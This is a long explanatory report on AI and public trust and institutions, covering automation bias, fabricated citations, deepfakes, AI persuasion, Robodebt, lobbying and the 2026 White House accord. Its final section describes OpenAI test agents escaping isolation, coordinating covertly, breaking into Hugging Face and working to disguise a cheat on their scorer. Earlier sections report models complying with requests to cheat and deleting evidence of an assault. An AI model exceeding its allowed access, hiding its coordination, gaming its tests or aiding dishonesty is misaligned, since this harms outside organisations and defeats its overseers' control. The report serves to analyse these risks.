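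The benefits of AI advice can outweigh the harm from misplaced trust. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them more serious.

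Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists predictions from a system that was more accurate than about two thirds of them. On average the predictions did not improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Training these radiologists to be more sceptical of AI would probably make their diagnoses worse.

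These studies don't support a general rule about whether people trust AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the software's design and how accountable the user is.

Asking an AI system to explain its answers can increase over-reliance, according to the research *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, but it uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

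### Invented citations

Many lawyers have not checked the citations AI gives them, which should be one of the easiest parts of its answers to check because anyone can look up whether a court case exists. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

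The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out mistakes that nobody caught and filings in which AI caused no trouble, so it can't be used to show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake. The total could triple in under ten months because more people use AI, because judges have learned to look for fakes, or both.

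Many of those caught were representing themselves and had no legal training, but the list also includes judges. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having relied on invented material. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on nonexistent legal authorities.

Some specialist legal tools search a database of real cases before they answer, which should make invention less likely. They still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer may also check such a tool's answers less carefully than a general chatbot's because the tool comes from a legal publisher.

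Governments have also paid for reports with false citations. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on Australia's welfare system. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The following month, journalists in Newfoundland and Labrador found false citations in a health workforce plan for which the Canadian province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. The firm said it had used AI to support a small number of the citations.

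The US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report of May 2025 cited studies that do not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and did not confirm that AI was responsible.

These cases came to light because a reader could prove that a source did not exist. It is much harder to catch an AI system that misstates the findings of a real study or that leaves out the best evidence against a policy.

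### The liar's dividend

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that investigators showed it was authentic. Ardol was trying to benefit from what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend, which is the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. The claim doesn't seem to have worked well, since most people who responded to it were distrustful and many pointed to his reputation.

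Experiments show that such lies can work. Before *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), the main evidence came from five experiments in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a false statement from the politician dismissing the story as fake. When participants read about the scandal in text, the lie increased support for the politician. In one experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who had not responded, but only 32% to 34% opposed one who had lied. When participants saw the scandal on video, the lie usually made no difference.

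Grohmann and colleagues found that video no longer gave this protection in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring their words and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the false claim and 3.0 after the apology.

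Some of that gap may come from the apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, and the experiment had no comparison group in which the politician stayed silent. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of the gap to people believing the video was fake. The result is good evidence that lying can serve a politician better than confessing, but weaker evidence that people have stopped believing what they see.

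Teaching people how convincing fakes have become could also make false denials more persuasive, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Grohmann and colleagues cite research in which awareness of misinformation made people doubt accurate information too. Anyone evaluating lessons in spotting fakes should therefore also check whether people still believe genuine recordings.

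Using AI to check for fakes can also lead people to distrust genuine material. During Japan's 2026 lower house election, the chatbot Grok wrongly flagged a candidate's video of the crowd at his rally as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*. The article calls this an example of the liar's dividend, although the false claim came from a chatbot's mistake rather than a lie. Anyone who believed Grok would have trusted the chatbot too much and the genuine video too little. Similar mistakes are likely. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the popular chatbots the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

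### What deepfakes have done to elections

Fakes have so far had less effect on elections than many people feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, December 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a WIRED collection of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged that 39 of the 78 were not meant to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. They estimated that each deceptive fake could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

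In misinformation about the 2024 US election, the News Literacy Project, a US non-profit, found conventionally edited or mislabelled material seven times as often as AI-generated material. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, because people look for stories that suit what they already believe. Additional misinformation mostly reaches partisans whose minds are made up.

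The authors had predicted this result, and a list of known deepfakes leaves out any that fooled everyone. Their cost estimates are also for single fakes. At a few hundred dollars each, one video is cheap, but 10,000 different ones are expensive. They answer that distribution is the main constraint, since a cheaply made fake still needs an audience.

A case from October 2026 weakens that answer. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. AI helped the operatives reach the outlets' existing audiences by making the reporters and their copy convincing. Nobody has shown how many readers believed the stories.

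Evidence from later elections mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 187,778 social media posts and found that 5.9% of election-related images were deepfakes. Most were harmless or non-political, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of views on X.

AI-generated political advertisements did not seem to sway voters in the US midterms of November 2026, although spending on them rose to more than $187 million from about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One advertisement showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he won his race. More than 90% of that spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going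 anywhere* (2026).

Those defeats don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, because the same candidates might have lost by more without them. Many of the advertisements were also too absurd to fool anyone, but a Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 voters would not be able to tell fake from real. In an experiment described by PsyPost, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among people who knew that the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not undo the damage. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but it could still affect someone who voted the next day.

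### How persuasive AI is in conversation

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, which a video can't do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the paper in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

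Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted to an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
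| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each lead measured against the AI used in that experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

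The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had read more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

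In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, but gifts this small don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

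The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. Participants were paid, and the attitude conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from a voter, but a chatbot that people already consult every day would not.

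Labeling text as AI-generated may not protect readers. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. The labels identify who wrote a message, but not which of its claims are false.

### Whether AI is to blame for falling trust

People act as if they trust AI more than they say they do. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes.

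In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. This question doesn't measure trust, since someone could be worried about jobs and still trust a chatbot's medical advice.

A US survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation shows the same gap between opinion and use. Only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five voters planned to use it to research a race, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). About 40% had already received election details from an AI search summary. Low trust in AI therefore doesn't reliably show that people check what it tells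 them.

Trust in institutions is a separate matter, and much of its decline came before generative AI. In polls by Gallup, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly fell from 72% in 1976 to 34% in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots and deepfakes barely existed during that period, so they cannot explain the 38-point fall. AI may have caused part of the further drop to 28% by 2025, but trust had fallen faster between 2018 and 2022, from 45% to 34%.

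In the American experiments, false claims that a scandal was fake generally did not reduce trust in the media, and in the German one they had no significant effect. However, each participant saw only one or two such claims, and seeing them for years might have a larger effect. Grohmann and colleagues found that people who thought the genuine video was fake tended to trust the media less, but those people may have distrusted the media before they saw it.

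Experts told CNA that the real harm of the midterm campaigns might be a slow loss of trust. That is possible, and Kasirzadeh and Bales expect this kind of damage to build up. To show that AI caused it, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare those who see a lot of AI-generated material with similar people who see little. Even then, distrust could be the cause rather than the effect, because people who already distrust newspapers and officials may be more likely to seek out the sites where fakes circulate.

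## How AI can corrupt institutions

People are sometimes right to distrust an institution, because it has stopped doing its job. In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig compares this to holding a magnet beside a compass, which still works but no longer points north. He defines institutional corruption as a regular and deliberate influence that is legal, or even ethical by current standards, but that diverts an institution from its purpose or makes the purpose harder to achieve. Weakening public trust also counts if the institution needs that trust to do its work.

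An inspector who takes a €5,000 bribe to approve an unsafe building knowingly breaks the law. But builders could also corrupt an inspection agency legally, by regularly hiring former inspectors who had been lenient. In lectures described in the University of Chicago Magazine, Lessig made a similar point about elected officials who listen mainly to the donors they depend on.

Lessig's definition leaves out laziness and other problems that nobody causes on purpose. It also doesn't imply that every corrupting influence is bad. The Washington Post's reporting weakened Richard Nixon's presidency, but Lessig thinks democracy justified this.

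Of the ways AI may harm institutions, only AI companies' influence over their regulators clearly fits Lessig's definition. AI can also make cheating easier, hide who is responsible for a decision, and weaken staff expertise. Some of this is illegal and much of it is unplanned, so Lessig would probably not call it corruption, but it can also stop an institution from doing its job.

### Why delegation makes cheating easier

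Organisations stay honest partly because people refuse dishonest orders. An accountant whose boss wants to hide a loss may say no or tell the auditors. Her boss also has to tell her what he wants, which may embarrass him enough to stop. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using AI removes both obstacles.

In their first experiment, 597 people in the United States each saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Someone who always claimed a six would earn 60 cents, compared with about 35 for telling the truth. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

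| Who reported the rolls, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data the participant picked | about 50% |
| A machine, with a dial set between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

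The figure for the dial probably overstates how dishonest people were, because the researchers counted participants as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. But at least a third of those who cheated chose maximum profit. The dial let them ask for more money without having to ask for a lie. Similarly, a manager could tell an AI agent to reduce spending on benefits without having to say which genuine claims he wants it to refuse.

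Written instructions produced much less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for a human assistant and for an AI model, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and people did not ask for significantly more of it from the AI than from the human. But when the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the human assistants complied 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 93% of the time, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work. The human assistants who refused gave up a bonus they would have earned for obeying.

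The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which people declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. Human assistants complied with 26% of the fully dishonest requests, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. Three other models also complied more often than people. Reminding the models to be honest helped somewhat. Adding an explicit ban on that exact form of cheating straight after the user's request worked best, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every possible way to cheat.

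These were tiny sums, and the models are now old. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026 with a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company whose chief executive had apparently attacked an employee for discovering fraud. The executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages, including a call for help. Each model was tested ten times, and twelve of them deleted evidence in at least half of their tests. The other four, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, never did. One of these, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time.

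Both studies tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully on die rolls but never helped to cover up the attack. A model that refuses to take part in an obvious crime may still help with petty dishonesty, which is closer to much of what goes wrong in an office. Rivasseau used only one scenario, told the models to obey the chief executive and protect profits, and did not test any people for comparison, so his results don't show how models would behave in a real company.

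AI could also make some cheating easier to prove, if investigators can get the records. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A boss can hint at what he wants in conversation, but an instruction to an AI agent usually leaves a written record.

### When automation hides who is responsible

An automated system can issue thousands of wrong decisions without an official deciding each case. The two best-documented cases, from Australia and the Netherlands, involved older automated systems rather than anything like today's chatbots or agents.

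Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The scheme could assume the person had earned that amount every fortnight, even when out of work, and demand repayment of benefits that had been paid correctly.

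The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In total, it demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Australia's current government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement.

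A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It identified at least three suicides that seemed to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, and the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident there were other such tragedies.

Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but people, not the software, kept it going for almost three more years. The commission heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. Holmes accused two former ministers of misleading the media and another of failing to satisfy himself that it was lawful. SBS reports that a later investigation found 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct but named only two, both former department heads. Automation let officials send out debts on a huge scale and left each recipient to prove that a calculation was wrong.

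The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. A small mistake on a form could lead it to demand back everything a family had received, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). When one couple fell behind on repayments, their fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000 and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families according to that article, or 3,104 according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

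The tax office used software to pick out risky-looking applications, partly by checking whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. But people handled the applications the software picked out, and the demand for full repayment was their policy. A parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government stepped down. In 2024 another committee described the state as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

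Compensation has also gone badly, with the state struggling to tell which parents it had wrongly treated as fraudsters. The government decided to pay every affected parent €30,000 quickly and assess larger claims later. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 people who were not really victims had received this much or more, despite warnings from officials (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

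Newer AI has not yet caused a known scandal of this size. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Many had been on holiday, but the records did not show their return. HMRC's check, like Robodebt, used simple data matching rather than newer AI.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes an AI tool that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model read only the first few pages of each contract and valued more than 1,000 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Staff also reviewed its suggestions, so it is hard to tell which cancellations were the model's fault. An official can blame the software for a bad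 cancellation, and the engineer can reply that an official approved it.

### Whether reliance on AI erodes expertise

Mistakes like these are easier to correct while somebody in the office still knows how to do the work without the software. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue that AI will wear away this knowledge. They focus on the rule of law, higher education and a free press, and claim that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

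*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) argues that AI can do this harm even when nobody misuses it. For example, a new caseworker who doesn't understand a rule might once have asked an older colleague. If several people asked the same question, the colleague might realise that the rule was badly written and get it changed. A chatbot could give each of them a correct answer, but nobody in the office would learn that they were all confused.

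Some evidence supports the claim about expertise, although the best of it comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, might explain part of the drop.

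The evidence that AI corrupts institutional decisions is mixed. Judges and official reports have relied on invented sources, but other courts and outside readers caught them, so people who knew the subject were still checking. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI isolates people is harder to test, because researchers would have to compare similar offices with and without AI for long enough to see whether staff stopped consulting one another.

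The prediction that AI will destroy these institutions will come true only if the damage outpaces the repairs for years. Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that the real power of institutions is their ability to adapt, and courts are adapting when they penalise lawyers for fake citations. Hartzog and Silbey would reply that institutions adapt through relationships between people, and that AI weakens these too. If so, repairs would get slower as the damage grew, but nobody has measured this in a court, a university or a newspaper.

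The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, admired the paper but objected to its title. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he argues that its criticisms apply to current generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI. The distinction matters for policy because a court could ban chatbots from drafting judgments and still use software to find old cases.

Losing expertise would be serious even if no institution collapsed. If an agency's staff could no longer assess a claim, the agency would have to keep its software even if the software performed badly, which would speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The agency would also have to rely on the supplier to explain what had gone wrong.

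### How AI companies influence their overseers

Regulators of AI may already be in that position. They need technical knowledge held mostly by the companies they oversee, and those companies have a lot of money to spend on politics. This is the kind of influence Lessig described, because it is legal, regular and deliberate.

OpenAI's spending on lobbying the US federal government rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. A campaign group called Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes many state AI laws, saying that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies down and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports stronger safeguards. AI companies don't all want the same policies, but a candidate who needs either group's money has a reason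 to care more about what those companies think than about what voters think.

Showing that this influence changed a particular decision is much harder. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine advanced models for national security risks before their release. The order provides for about a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies can also decline to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Many AI companies make the same argument, but he could have reached that view without their influence.

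In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework his officials would use for these reviews. If the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are or whether companies shaped them.

Governments also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence about AI safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers do a large share of their own safety testing, so they are the main judges of their own products. They do this testing partly because they have the unreleased models, the computers to run them and the staff who understand them. A company could report every result truthfully and still mislead a regulator, because it chooses which tests to run and when to stop looking for problems.

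### Promises that companies can withdraw

Where no law applies, the public has to rely on what companies promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models. Under its new safety policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

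Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk. The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have foreseen the competition when it made the pledge. The same argument also applies to any company that isn't far ahead, which in a close race could be every company.

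This is not a clear case of institutional corruption in Lessig's sense. Competitors put pressure on Anthropic by building better models, but nobody has shown that they were trying to make it abandon the pledge. Anthropic also announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the pledge. Still, the company was free to release itself from the pledge, and it did so when the pledge had become harder to keep.

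On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the steps are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding".

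Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies wanted to give customers and the American people confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

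In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. This wording is too vague for anyone to violate. The official also points out that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

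The companies have since agreed to some dates, which makes the accord easier to check. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Their board committees will also "aim" to meet by then. Anyone will be able to see whether a company hired an auditor on time, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good.

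Business Standard reports that the accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the security-assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work, but her question is a good one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An auditor of advanced AI might be under more pressure than those agencies were, because only six companies have signed the accord and losing one as a client could mean losing a large part of its business.

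The government's own oversight has a similar weakness. Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, which will also consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Regulators have good reasons to listen to the companies they oversee, but letting those companies help choose their overseer makes a demanding one less likely.

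The best argument for the accord is that Congress might have taken years to pass a law, while the signatories could agree in a day. The text also accepts that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, and lawmakers would learn from the voluntary audits what works. But the accord could equally give Congress an excuse to do nothing. Its first real test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model a company is about to release.

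### AI that exposes corruption

Auditors can also use AI, and it has helped them find fraud that people missed. The US Treasury credits machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. That is the agency's own figure, and it doesn't show how much the Treasury would have recovered without machine learning.

*A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025) describes a model that uses Brazilian towns' budgets to predict which ones had corrupt governments. Brazil had audited towns at random for years, so the researchers could check the predictions against what auditors had found. In a simulation based on those audits, they estimated that auditors who followed the model would catch almost twice as many corrupt towns as they would with the same number of random audits. If officials knew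 how the model worked, they might learn to hide theft in parts of the budget it didn't use.

Software can also find dishonest companies. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, studied Swiss construction contracts, some of which had gone to companies that secretly agreed on their bids. Such companies tend to leave unusual patterns in their prices, and a model trained on these patterns correctly classified more than 80% of the contracts as rigged or honest.

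How officials use such a result matters as much as its accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 contracts were rigged and a model correctly classified 80% of the rigged contracts and 80% of the honest ones, it would flag 40 rigged contracts and 190 honest ones. An auditor who investigated all 230 would find four fifths of the rigged contracts while checking less than a quarter of the total. An agency that fined all 230 companies would punish 190 honest ones and leave them to prove their innocence, as Robodebt's victims had to.

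## Whether the agent incidents of 2026 were ordinary accidents or loss of control

Robodebt kept issuing false debts because ministers and officials chose not to stop it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and OpenAI took nine days to realise what they had done. Some writers consider the incident an accident with familiar causes, while others consider it an early loss of control.

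### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI left out several of the safeguards it uses for customers, because they would have obscured what the models could do. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another.

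OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found and used an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

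OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the trouble back two months, to 12 May, when an agent in training left the first message on an internal server, asking others for a missing file. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen signs of both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the agents' message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

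On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials already exposed in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents started running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. They had also used an account and a rented server belonging to customers of two other companies.

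Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with catching the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking, so the staff ran an open model on their own computers. They recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a later company timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

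The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, had stopped running early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reported the attack to the police. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

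OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face incident only because its agents had moved on to its own systems. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity there, and by then agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face, began shutting down the tests, and disclosed its part publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down what it believed were the last running versions of the research model's family, but it then found another and shut that down on 29 July.

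Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

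### Why the agents did it

METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. But within about four hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the string, so much of their work on the board over the next few days went into making a cheat look legitimate.

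OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted the string they already had, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the evidence but is only partly reassuring, because an agent can break into systems in pursuit of a narrow goal. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines regardless of what the agents were looking for.

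### The case for an ordinary accident

The closest precedent may be the Morris worm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, tried to measure the size of the early internet by releasing a program that copied itself from computer to computer. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence overnight.

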